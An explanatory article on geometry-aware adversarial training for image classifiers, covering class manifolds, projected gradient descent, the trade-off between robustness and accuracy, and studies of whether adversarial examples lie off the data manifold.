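# Geometry-Aware Adversarial Training: Learning Class Manifolds to Generate Realistic Adversarial Examples

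## What are adversarial training and class manifolds?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning classifier on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make it err. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against such attacks, but it usually lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Geometry-aware adversarial training is a family of methods meant to avoid that loss. Researchers first learn from data which inputs are realistic for each class, a set they call the class manifold, and then use this set to build or guide the altered inputs. Most of this work concerns images.

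### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier processes an image as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and airplane, has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, so each picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

An adversarial example is a point that lies very close to a real image but that the classifier gets wrong. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker starts with an image x and looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a wrong class. The limit ε is called the pixel budget. Researchers most often measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single colour value, written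 ‖δ‖∞. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People often cannot see a change this small. Apart from the limit on δ, the definition does not require x + δ to look like a real photograph. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call examples found without that requirement regular adversarial examples.

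Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may change every image within a stated budget. One normally trained network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. An image counts as robustly classified only if no change within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Researchers can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks, typically the four-part set AutoAttack, and count the images on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these did not.

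### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training works by way of a loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is high when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y of the input x a low probability. The training algorithm adjusts θ to make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

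$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most raises the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss under that worst change low on average over the data. If the loss in brackets is small for an image, no allowed change makes the network misclassify it.

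Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The algorithm first computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each colour value increases. It keeps only the signs and moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. For example, a colour value that starts at 100 with a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and its gradient entry is positive, a step of size 2 takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the entry is negative, the step takes it to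 105, which the projection leaves unchanged because it is within the range.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, then trained the network on the altered images with their original labels. The attack must be rerun each time an image is reused, because the network has changed since.

PGD is a crude search and might not get close to the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and found peaks of very similar height with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare higher peak. They also trained networks on examples from a weaker search, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-size step.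 At the larger budgets, these networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Results have improved considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best normally trained model.

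### The manifold hypothesis

An image made by setting 3,072 colour values at random will almost certainly look like static. Recognisable images are extremely rare among all possible images, and they are related to each other. For example, slightly brightening or rotating a photograph produces another plausible photograph. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is, roughly, a set that looks flat up close. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one.

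Photographs of a single object illustrate the idea. In *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) analysed photographs of one car from viewpoints 5 degrees apart around a circle. Each photograph has 384 by 288 pixels, so it is a point in 110,592 dimensions, yet only the viewing angle differs between photographs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Twenty directions accounted for 91.5% of the variation. Plotted along the first three, the photographs formed a closed loop, a bent and twisted copy of the circle of camera positions.

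Free rotation of an object has three dimensions instead of one, and a movable lamp would add a couple more, which is still very few next to the number of pixels. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, rendered computer models of objects such as sports cars and a sofa under rotations of one, two and three dimensions. They call the resulting set of images the object's pose image manifold. They found that these manifolds are smooth but curved, so a pixel-by-pixel average of two views of a sofa is generally not a view of a sofa. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point with pictures of faces, where a path along the manifold passes through valid images, while straight-line mixing usually gives noisy or implausible ones.

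All the real inputs in a data set lie near a surface called the data manifold. A class manifold is the part of that surface that belongs to one class. The manifold for "cat", for example, includes changes in pose, lighting and background as well as differences between cats. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown and colleagues found that common image data sets fall into disconnected parts, that class labels identify those parts fairly well, and that the number of dimensions differs between classes. This supports learning one manifold per class, as several methods in this field do.

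Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. Their method uses the distances between neighbouring images and underestimates the dimension unless the number of images is very large, so 20 is best read as a lower bound. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) describes the manifold hypothesis as controversial for natural images, but cites a number of experiments in its favour. In the car example, a known cause, the camera angle, generates the manifold, but there is no such list of causes for photographs of cats, so researchers assume a manifold exists and then approximate it.

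### Tangent and normal directions

At any point on a manifold, the tangent directions run along the manifold and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. The number of independent tangent directions equals the manifold's dimension. Any small change to an image splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. If a CIFAR-10 class has 20 dimensions, an attacker who can change pixels freely has 20 independent tangent directions and 3,052 normal ones.

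A two-dimensional example shows how this affects an attack. Suppose every real input lies on the line through the origin in the direction of the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), so this line is the manifold. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss at some point on the line is g = (−4, 3.5).

The tangent part of g has length g · u = (−4)(0.6) + (3.5)(0.8) = 0.4, so as a vector it is 0.4u = (0.24, 0.32). The normal part is the remainder, (−4.24, 3.18), which has length 5.3. An attacker who follows the gradient freely therefore moves about thirteen times as far away from the line as along it, and ends up at a point unlike any real input.

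PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, but the outcome is similar. With a budget of ε per coordinate, the sign step is (−ε, ε). It goes 0.2ε along the line and 1.4ε away from it, and to a first approximation it raises the loss by 4ε + 3.5ε = 7.5ε. An attacker who has to stay on the line within the same budget can move at most (0.75ε, ε), which raises the loss by only 0.5ε, a fifteenth as much. Raising the loss as much on the line would take a much larger step, which is one reason attacks restricted to a manifold tend to have their own budget. These numbers are invented, and whether the gradients of trained networks point mostly away from the data in this way would have to be measured.

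On a curved manifold, a straight step in a tangent direction moves off the manifold. From a point on a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of length 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) handles this by first projecting the step onto the tangent directions and then projecting the new point back onto the manifold.

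All of this requires a description of the manifold, which usually comes from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its code. The decoder turns a code back into an image, and training makes the output resemble the original. The space of codes is called the latent space. Stutz and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate pair for each class, with codes of only ten numbers. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs trace out a surface in image space, which serves as the learned manifold. Changing one number of the code slightly moves the image along this surface, which gives a tangent direction. In the example of the line, the decoder would turn a code t into the point t(0.6, 0.8). The slope of the loss with respect to t is then 0.4, which is the tangent part of the gradient without the normal part. An attacker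 can therefore stay on the learned manifold by perturbing the code, within a latent budget η, instead of the pixels.

### The proposal and its two readings

An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered input that stays on the manifold of its own class but that the classifier gets wrong. The restriction to its own class is necessary because an attacker who could move anywhere among realistic images could change a handwritten 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answered "6" would be correct. Stutz and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the original label remain the most probable one under the true distribution of the data.

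A proposed explanation for why adversarial training lowers accuracy motivates this field. Regular adversarial examples mostly look like real images overlaid with noise. According to Stutz and colleagues, a network trained on them has to learn these seemingly random patterns on top of the actual task, which makes the task harder. Mahler and colleagues go further and suggest that adversarial training that ignores the geometry of the data "seems to be a root cause" of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If they are right, training on adversarial examples that are realistic members of their class should not reduce accuracy.

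That conclusion can mean two things. On one reading, the aim is higher clean accuracy. On-manifold examples are hard but genuine cases, so training on them should help a classifier with ordinary inputs it has not seen before. The test compares its clean accuracy with that of a normally trained network and involves no pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues propose this use for on-manifold adversarial training.

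Under the more ambitious reading, the classifier should withstand any pixel change within ε, realistic or not, and still match a normally trained network on clean images. Withstanding realistic changes does not guarantee this. Suppose two classifiers for the line in the plane agree at every point on it, but as soon as an input leaves the line, the first classifier's output changes steeply while the second's barely changes. Their losses are identical on every on-manifold example, so training on such examples alone does not favor the second, even though only the second would resist a pixel attack.

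Some methods therefore keep the usual pixel budget and use the manifold only to guide the search within it. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) uses a variant of PGD that keeps the usual limit on ‖δ‖∞ but favours changes that stay close to realistic data.

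## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Geometry-aware training uses more realistic adversarial examples, which should prevent the loss of accuracy if unrealistic examples cause it, but no choice of examples will help if the loss is a property of the data. Researchers have also blamed small training sets, networks that are too simple, and classifiers that become too insensitive to real differences between images.

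### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones. The reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

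Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature then carries almost no information about the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. This change is small compared with the features' standard deviation of 1, but it makes the sign of the weak features' average wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

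Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against this attacker, a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Among 100 typical unaltered inputs, the reliable feature conflicts with the weak features in the 5 where it is wrong. Among 100 attacked inputs, it conflicts with them in the 95 where it is right, because the attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish these two situations, so whenever it follows the reliable feature in a conflict, it gets the attacked input right and the unaltered one wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only one error in 100 unaltered inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95 attacked inputs right, which is 19% and matches the formula, 0.95/0.05 × 1%. With 96% clean accuracy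 the limit is 76%, and more training data would not raise either limit. A classifier that uses the reliable feature alone has 95% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

On this account, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it teaches the network to ignore features that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas and colleagues later argued that real images contain such features, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites their argument as one of the main explanations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) based a training method on it in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They let the attack change only the less important parts of each training image, so that the network can still learn fragile but useful features from the rest. Clean accuracy rose, and the networks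 stayed fairly robust. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because an attack that cannot change some of the pixels is weaker, and training against weaker attacks usually lowers accuracy less, whatever the cause.

### Does the attacker change the true label?

Stutz and colleagues object that the altered inputs in this task are not adversarial examples by their definition, because the original label is no longer the most probable one. They checked this in a version of the task with one weak feature, for an input whose reliable feature indicated the wrong label.

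The objection also holds for the full task and the more common kind of input, in which the reliable feature is correct. If the true label is +1, the reliable feature alone gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of +1. The weak features add 2η times their sum to the logarithm of the odds. After the attack, this contribution is typically −2dη², or −18 with the numbers above. The combined odds for the original label are then about 1 to 3.5 million. Although the weak features vary at random, the most probable label changes for more than 99% of attacked inputs.

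A defender of the task can reply that Stutz and colleagues' argument depends on their definition of an adversarial example, as they acknowledge. Under that definition, a changed input can be adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable. The Bayes classifier, which knows the true distribution of the data and always picks the most probable label, therefore has no adversarial examples. The definition thus rules out a trade-off for this classifier, whatever the data. Standard robustness tests do not apply this condition and count every change within the budget.

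A photograph's label also comes from a person. If an attack replaces faint patterns in a picture of a cat with ones statistically typical of dogs, a person won't notice and will still call it a cat. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks score higher than people on some benchmarks, and suggest that patterns of this kind may explain why.

The task is coherent, but it matters for image classifiers only if real images resemble its data. For that, a change within the usual pixel budget would have to be enough to make an image of one class statistically typical of another.

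### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gap between classes in four image collections by searching for the closest pair of images with different labels. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual budget |
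|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On the scale from 0 to 255, any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 54 in some colour value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. Among the datasets measured, the smallest gap relative to the attacker's budget is about three times that budget. These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and their bound requires the budget to be at least as large as the distance between the class means of a weak feature.

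Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gets it right.

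The proof uses the distance to the nearest possible member of each class, but no data set contains every possible member. A new photograph of a cat may be at least 56 away from every training image of another class and also more than 56 away from the nearest training image of a cat. The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier can exist, which is a good reason to doubt that these data sets make the loss of accuracy unavoidable, but it doesn't show how to find that classifier from 50,000 training images.

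### Theory on manifolds and flexible classifiers

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's robust error into two parts. The first is its error on unaltered inputs, and the second is its boundary error, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. If the most accurate classifier has almost no boundary error, robustness does not require giving up accuracy.

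Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, worked out when this happens for data on a manifold. In one of their models, a code z of k numbers comes from one of two normal distributions, one for each class. A matrix W turns the code into an input x = Wz with d coordinates, where d is larger than k. They proved that the boundary error of the Bayes classifier goes to zero as d grows, provided that

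$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} \to 0$$

Here p sets the measure of a change's size (p = 2 for its ordinary length, p = ∞ for the largest change to any coordinate), ε is the largest size allowed, and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches a change in the code. Changes perpendicular to the manifold don't affect the Bayes classifier's output, and a change of length ε along the manifold moves the code by at most ε/σ_min(W). If W spreads each number in the code over many coordinates, the attacker can hardly move the code.

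In the simplest case, W stretches all directions equally and each coordinate has a variance of 1, so σ_min(W) is √(d/k). If the limit is on the total length of the perturbation, an attacker achieves little when ε is much smaller than √(d/k). Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate of 35 dimensions for CIFAR-10, which would make √(d/k) about 9.4. But for the usual limit on each colour value, p is infinite and the expression becomes ε√k, which does not depend on the number of pixels. Higher resolution alone does not help here, because an attacker who may change every pixel gains as much from extra pixels as the classifier does. The theorem then requires a small ε and few latent dimensions.

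This theory does not cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Each weak feature in that task has independent noise, so the inputs fill all dimensions and do not lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

For x = Wz, Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that ordinary adversarial training of a linear classifier also drives the boundary error to zero, although the training algorithm has no information about W. The same happened in simulations of several nonlinear versions with 100 coordinates and 300 training samples. These data are much simpler than photographs, but the results show that a manifold can weaken the trade-off even if the training method doesn't use it.

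In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the decision region of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, for two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. The distance between the two regions is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. The two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so a small shift of the boundary lowers clean accuracy very little.

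An earlier bound by two of the same authors was proportional to ε^{1/(d+2)}. For CIFAR-10 dimensions and the usual budget, this factor is 0.999, so the bound was useless for images. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constants still grow with it. The result for finite data requires at least on the order of ε^{−1.5d} samples, a number with almost 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10. Morris and colleagues also assume that both classes have a continuous density over the whole region, whereas under the manifold hypothesis real images lie on a thin surface. Their theorem is strong evidence against a general conflict between robustness and accuracy, but it gives no usable estimate for photographs.

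### Simple networks and small training sets

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the network might be too simple to represent it. Nakkiran made this argument with a task that linear classifiers cannot solve both accurately and robustly, though more complex ones can. Yang and colleagues' measurements on MNIST are consistent with this explanation. They used TRADES, a training method from Zhang and colleagues that penalises the network for changing its output when the input changes within the budget. A heavy penalty lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. A larger network reached 99.51% with normal training and 99.59% with the same penalty.

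Limited network capacity is unlikely to be the main cause on harder data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that modern networks have enough capacity to fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. They attribute the drop in accuracy to training sets that are too small, and show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate.

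A small version of their argument has three input numbers, and the true output is the first of them, y = x₁. Among the coefficients that fit its data, the learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Given only the input (0, 0, 1) with output 0, it sets all coefficients to zero. Adding a second correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1, changes the coefficients to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the learner now wrongly relies on x₂. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough examples to cover all three directions would remove the error. Adversarial training may do something similar. It forces the network to fit the close surroundings of each training image, and with few images this can distort its predictions elsewhere.

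If this explanation is right, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does on CIFAR-10. However, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only once the training set was large. The two findings are compatible if the drop first grows with more data and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which this happens when the attacker is weak.

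Stutz and colleagues ran a more controlled test with synthetic data, which they could generate in unlimited amounts. Their images show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of normal training. That is a modest increase, but the images are small and simple, and half of the inputs in their adversarial training were unaltered.

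Photographs seem to need much more data. Raghunathan and colleagues tried a method called robust self-training on CIFAR-10. They trained a network normally, used it to label 500,000 additional photographs, and then trained a second network adversarially on all the images. They proved that this method completely removes the loss in accuracy for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10 in 2020, the second network had a clean accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training and 95.2% for normal training. Its robust accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Adding ten times as many images therefore recovered a bit more than half of the lost clean accuracy, and some loss still remained in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

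Yang and colleagues found another sign that generalisation is part of the problem when they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training set. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both rose, the network without dropout could not have been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off.

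### Noise off the manifold or flatness along it

Stutz and colleagues attribute adversarial training's large data requirement to the off-manifold noise that the network must learn on top of its actual task. On this view, the network needs examples for both, and the extra data is needed for off-manifold robustness.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods for making classifiers robust, including adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. They used an autoencoder to find the manifold's tangent directions at each image, then added random noise of a fixed size, either along the manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

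With all three methods, as the strength increased from zero, the output became less sensitive to noise off the manifold, while accuracy and sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, the networks also became less sensitive along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply at the same point. Srinivas and colleagues call this excessive robustness. In their account, off-manifold robustness barely reduces accuracy, and the loss comes when training makes the classifier less sensitive along the manifold, where it needs to respond to real differences between images.

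They support this with a simple argument about training that penalises the squared length of the classifier's gradient. The tangent and normal parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into two separate terms:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla_{\text{tangent}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{normal}} f\|^2$$

The training images lie on the manifold and do not constrain the normal part of the network's gradient, so the network can reduce that part without losing accuracy. Reducing the tangent part conflicts with accuracy because the output has to change somewhere between the cats and the dogs. This argument is weaker if classes lie on disconnected pieces, as Brown and colleagues found for common image data sets, because the classifier can then switch labels in the empty space between them.

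The experiment is also limited because random noise is much milder than an attack and the autoencoder only approximates the tangent directions. The measurement does not separate tangent directions that lead towards another class from those that only change pose or lighting, although flatness should harm accuracy only in the first kind. For example, when Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each photograph, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. A rotated photograph is still fairly realistic, so the result also fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that unrealistic examples are the ones that lower accuracy.

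The two explanations differ on whether accuracy should fall on the training images. If the classifier is too flat to separate the classes, it should do worse even on those images, as Srinivas and colleagues predict. If it has learned noise patterns from too few examples, it can fit the training images and fail on new ones. Yang and colleagues found both patterns. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of test images, compared with 93.81% of test images for a normally trained network. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from a failure to generalise, so excessive flatness is a poor explanation there. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with a heavy penalty lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the training images and 4.6 on the test images. Flattening would produce this pattern, but so could a network that is too small.

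Both explanations are probably right for different data and different strengths of training, but they imply different remedies. If off-manifold noise lowers accuracy, the remedy is to replace regular adversarial examples with realistic ones and accept less protection against pixel changes. If the cause is flatness along the manifold, training should still include off-manifold changes but limit the attack in tangent directions. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a classifier should be no more robust than the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier for photographs is unknown, so in practice this limit would have to come from a learned model of the data.

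## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

Replacing regular adversarial examples with on-manifold ones in training would change little if the regular ones were already realistic members of their class. Measurements show that the usual attacks leave the manifold, almost at right angles. The angle is weaker evidence about classifiers than it seems, because nearly every direction in pixel space is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. Attackers can also find errors on the manifold, and how common these are depends on the data and on how researchers define the manifold.

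### Projecting adversarial examples back

The distance from an adversarial example to the manifold is its distance to the nearest point on the manifold, called its projection. Stutz and colleagues could compute this distance accurately for their synthetic letters because they had the program that draws them. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers for shift, shear, scale and rotation determine all 784 pixels of an image. They searched over these six numbers for the image closest to each adversarial example.

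The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. If a perturbation of length 1 instead had a component of length 0.6 tangent to the manifold, the nearest manifold point would be about 0.6 from the original image, and the adversarial example would be only 0.8 from the manifold.

No such program exists for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through that image and 50 nearby training images. The distance from ordinary adversarial examples to this space again nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. Adversarial examples made on a learned manifold lay closer to it.

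They also give a theoretical reason why attacks leave the manifold. If a classifier has learned a class well, its loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a typical image. Moving along the manifold then barely changes the loss, so the gradient is almost perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves off it. The argument does not apply close to a class boundary, where the loss does change along the manifold.

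However, random noise would have given nearly the same measurements. If a manifold has k dimensions and the images have n, a random perturbation of length 1 has a tangent part of length about √(k/n). For 50 dimensions out of 784, this length is about 0.25, which leaves a distance of 0.97 from the flat space. For the six-dimensional letter manifold, the distance is 0.996. These experiments therefore show that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that classifiers are unusually weak in the perpendicular directions.

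Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared attacks with this random baseline. They trained autoencoders on three image datasets, used the decoders to find the tangent directions at each image, and split PGD perturbations into tangent and normal parts. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the tangent directions. Each share below is the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole perturbation, calculated from the paper's average ratios.

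| Data set | Dimensions of the learned manifold and of the images | Tangent share of the attack | Tangent share of a random direction | Distance to an error along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 27% | 14% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 18% | 20% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 18% | 15% | 5.7 times |

The attack was more perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The larger distances in the last column mostly follow from the tangent shares, because a classifier is roughly linear close to an image. If 18% of its gradient lies along the manifold, an attacker who must stay on the manifold needs about 1/0.18, or 5.6, times the distance. Attacks confined to the normal directions needed at most 3% more distance than unrestricted ones.

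This evidence suggests that adversarial examples leave the manifold mainly because many more directions lead away from it than along it. But the autoencoders only approximate the manifold, and those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered just two classes each.

The small tangent part was often meaningful to a person. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, it darkened the strokes that close the two loops, and in one that turned an airplane into a ship, it coloured the grass blue like the sea. The normal part looked like noise but accounted for almost all of the change in the classifier's output. The tangent part accounted for 8% of that change on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

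### Training on 66 million images from a known process

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a data set in which they could separate errors on the manifold from errors off it. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. Their program turns a code of 1,200 random numbers into 100 points along a curve, then computes both the label and a 60 by 60 pixel image from those points. Each image has 3,600 pixels but depends only on the points' 200 coordinates. The program can recompute the true label after any change to the code, so they did not have to assume that small changes preserve the label.

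A network trained on 66 million images, each used once, classified 98.75% of test images correctly. Accuracy was only 89.35% when the network was trained for the same number of steps on about 33,000 distinct images.

A pixel attack with perturbations of length 0.15, which are very hard to see, lowered accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the code, so that every altered image remained a genuine curve, the most damaging of the nine budgets tested left accuracy at 94.8%.

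Pixel budgets and code budgets have different units, so comparing just one of each would not have been fair. Trying nine budgets largely solves this problem. Raising the budget past the most damaging size did not help the attacker, because the change more often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify.

In a second test, Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a typical length of 4.8 to the training images. This is far more than the attack's 0.15, so they argue that the attacked images now lay inside a thickened manifold. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%. This is weaker evidence that leaving the manifold causes the errors, because training with noise also makes a classifier's output change more gradually, which should help against small pixel changes whatever causes the errors.

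The remaining errors were mostly on difficult images. To measure difficulty, Kindermans and Staats changed each image's code until the image's true label flipped, and recorded the smallest budget at which this happened. About 6% of all test images flipped at the smallest budget they tried, compared with 53% of the images the network misclassified without any attack. The share for errors from the code attack was between these two, and many of the curves look ambiguous to people. The pixel attack on the original network, by contrast, succeeded on almost any image, however far from the true boundary.

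At 120 by 120 pixels, the code attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. Noise training worked less well at this resolution, giving 88.52% accuracy against a pixel attack with the same average change per pixel as before. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely. Their training set was about 55 times as large as ImageNet's. A classifier of photographs has far fewer examples from which to learn its manifold, so it probably makes more errors on that manifold.

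### Errors between two spheres

Even a huge training set does not always remove errors on the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The spheres are the class manifolds. After each attack step, Gilmer and colleagues rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, which kept it on its own sphere.

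One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that misclassifies even a small share μ of the inner sphere. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

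$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. If μ is 1%, this value is 2.33, and in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10.

This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one picks as north. A point's height above the equator is typically about 1/√n. Of all regions of a given size, a cap around a pole is the farthest from the other points on average. But even a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts at a height of only 2.33/√n, so it is close to nearly all the other points.

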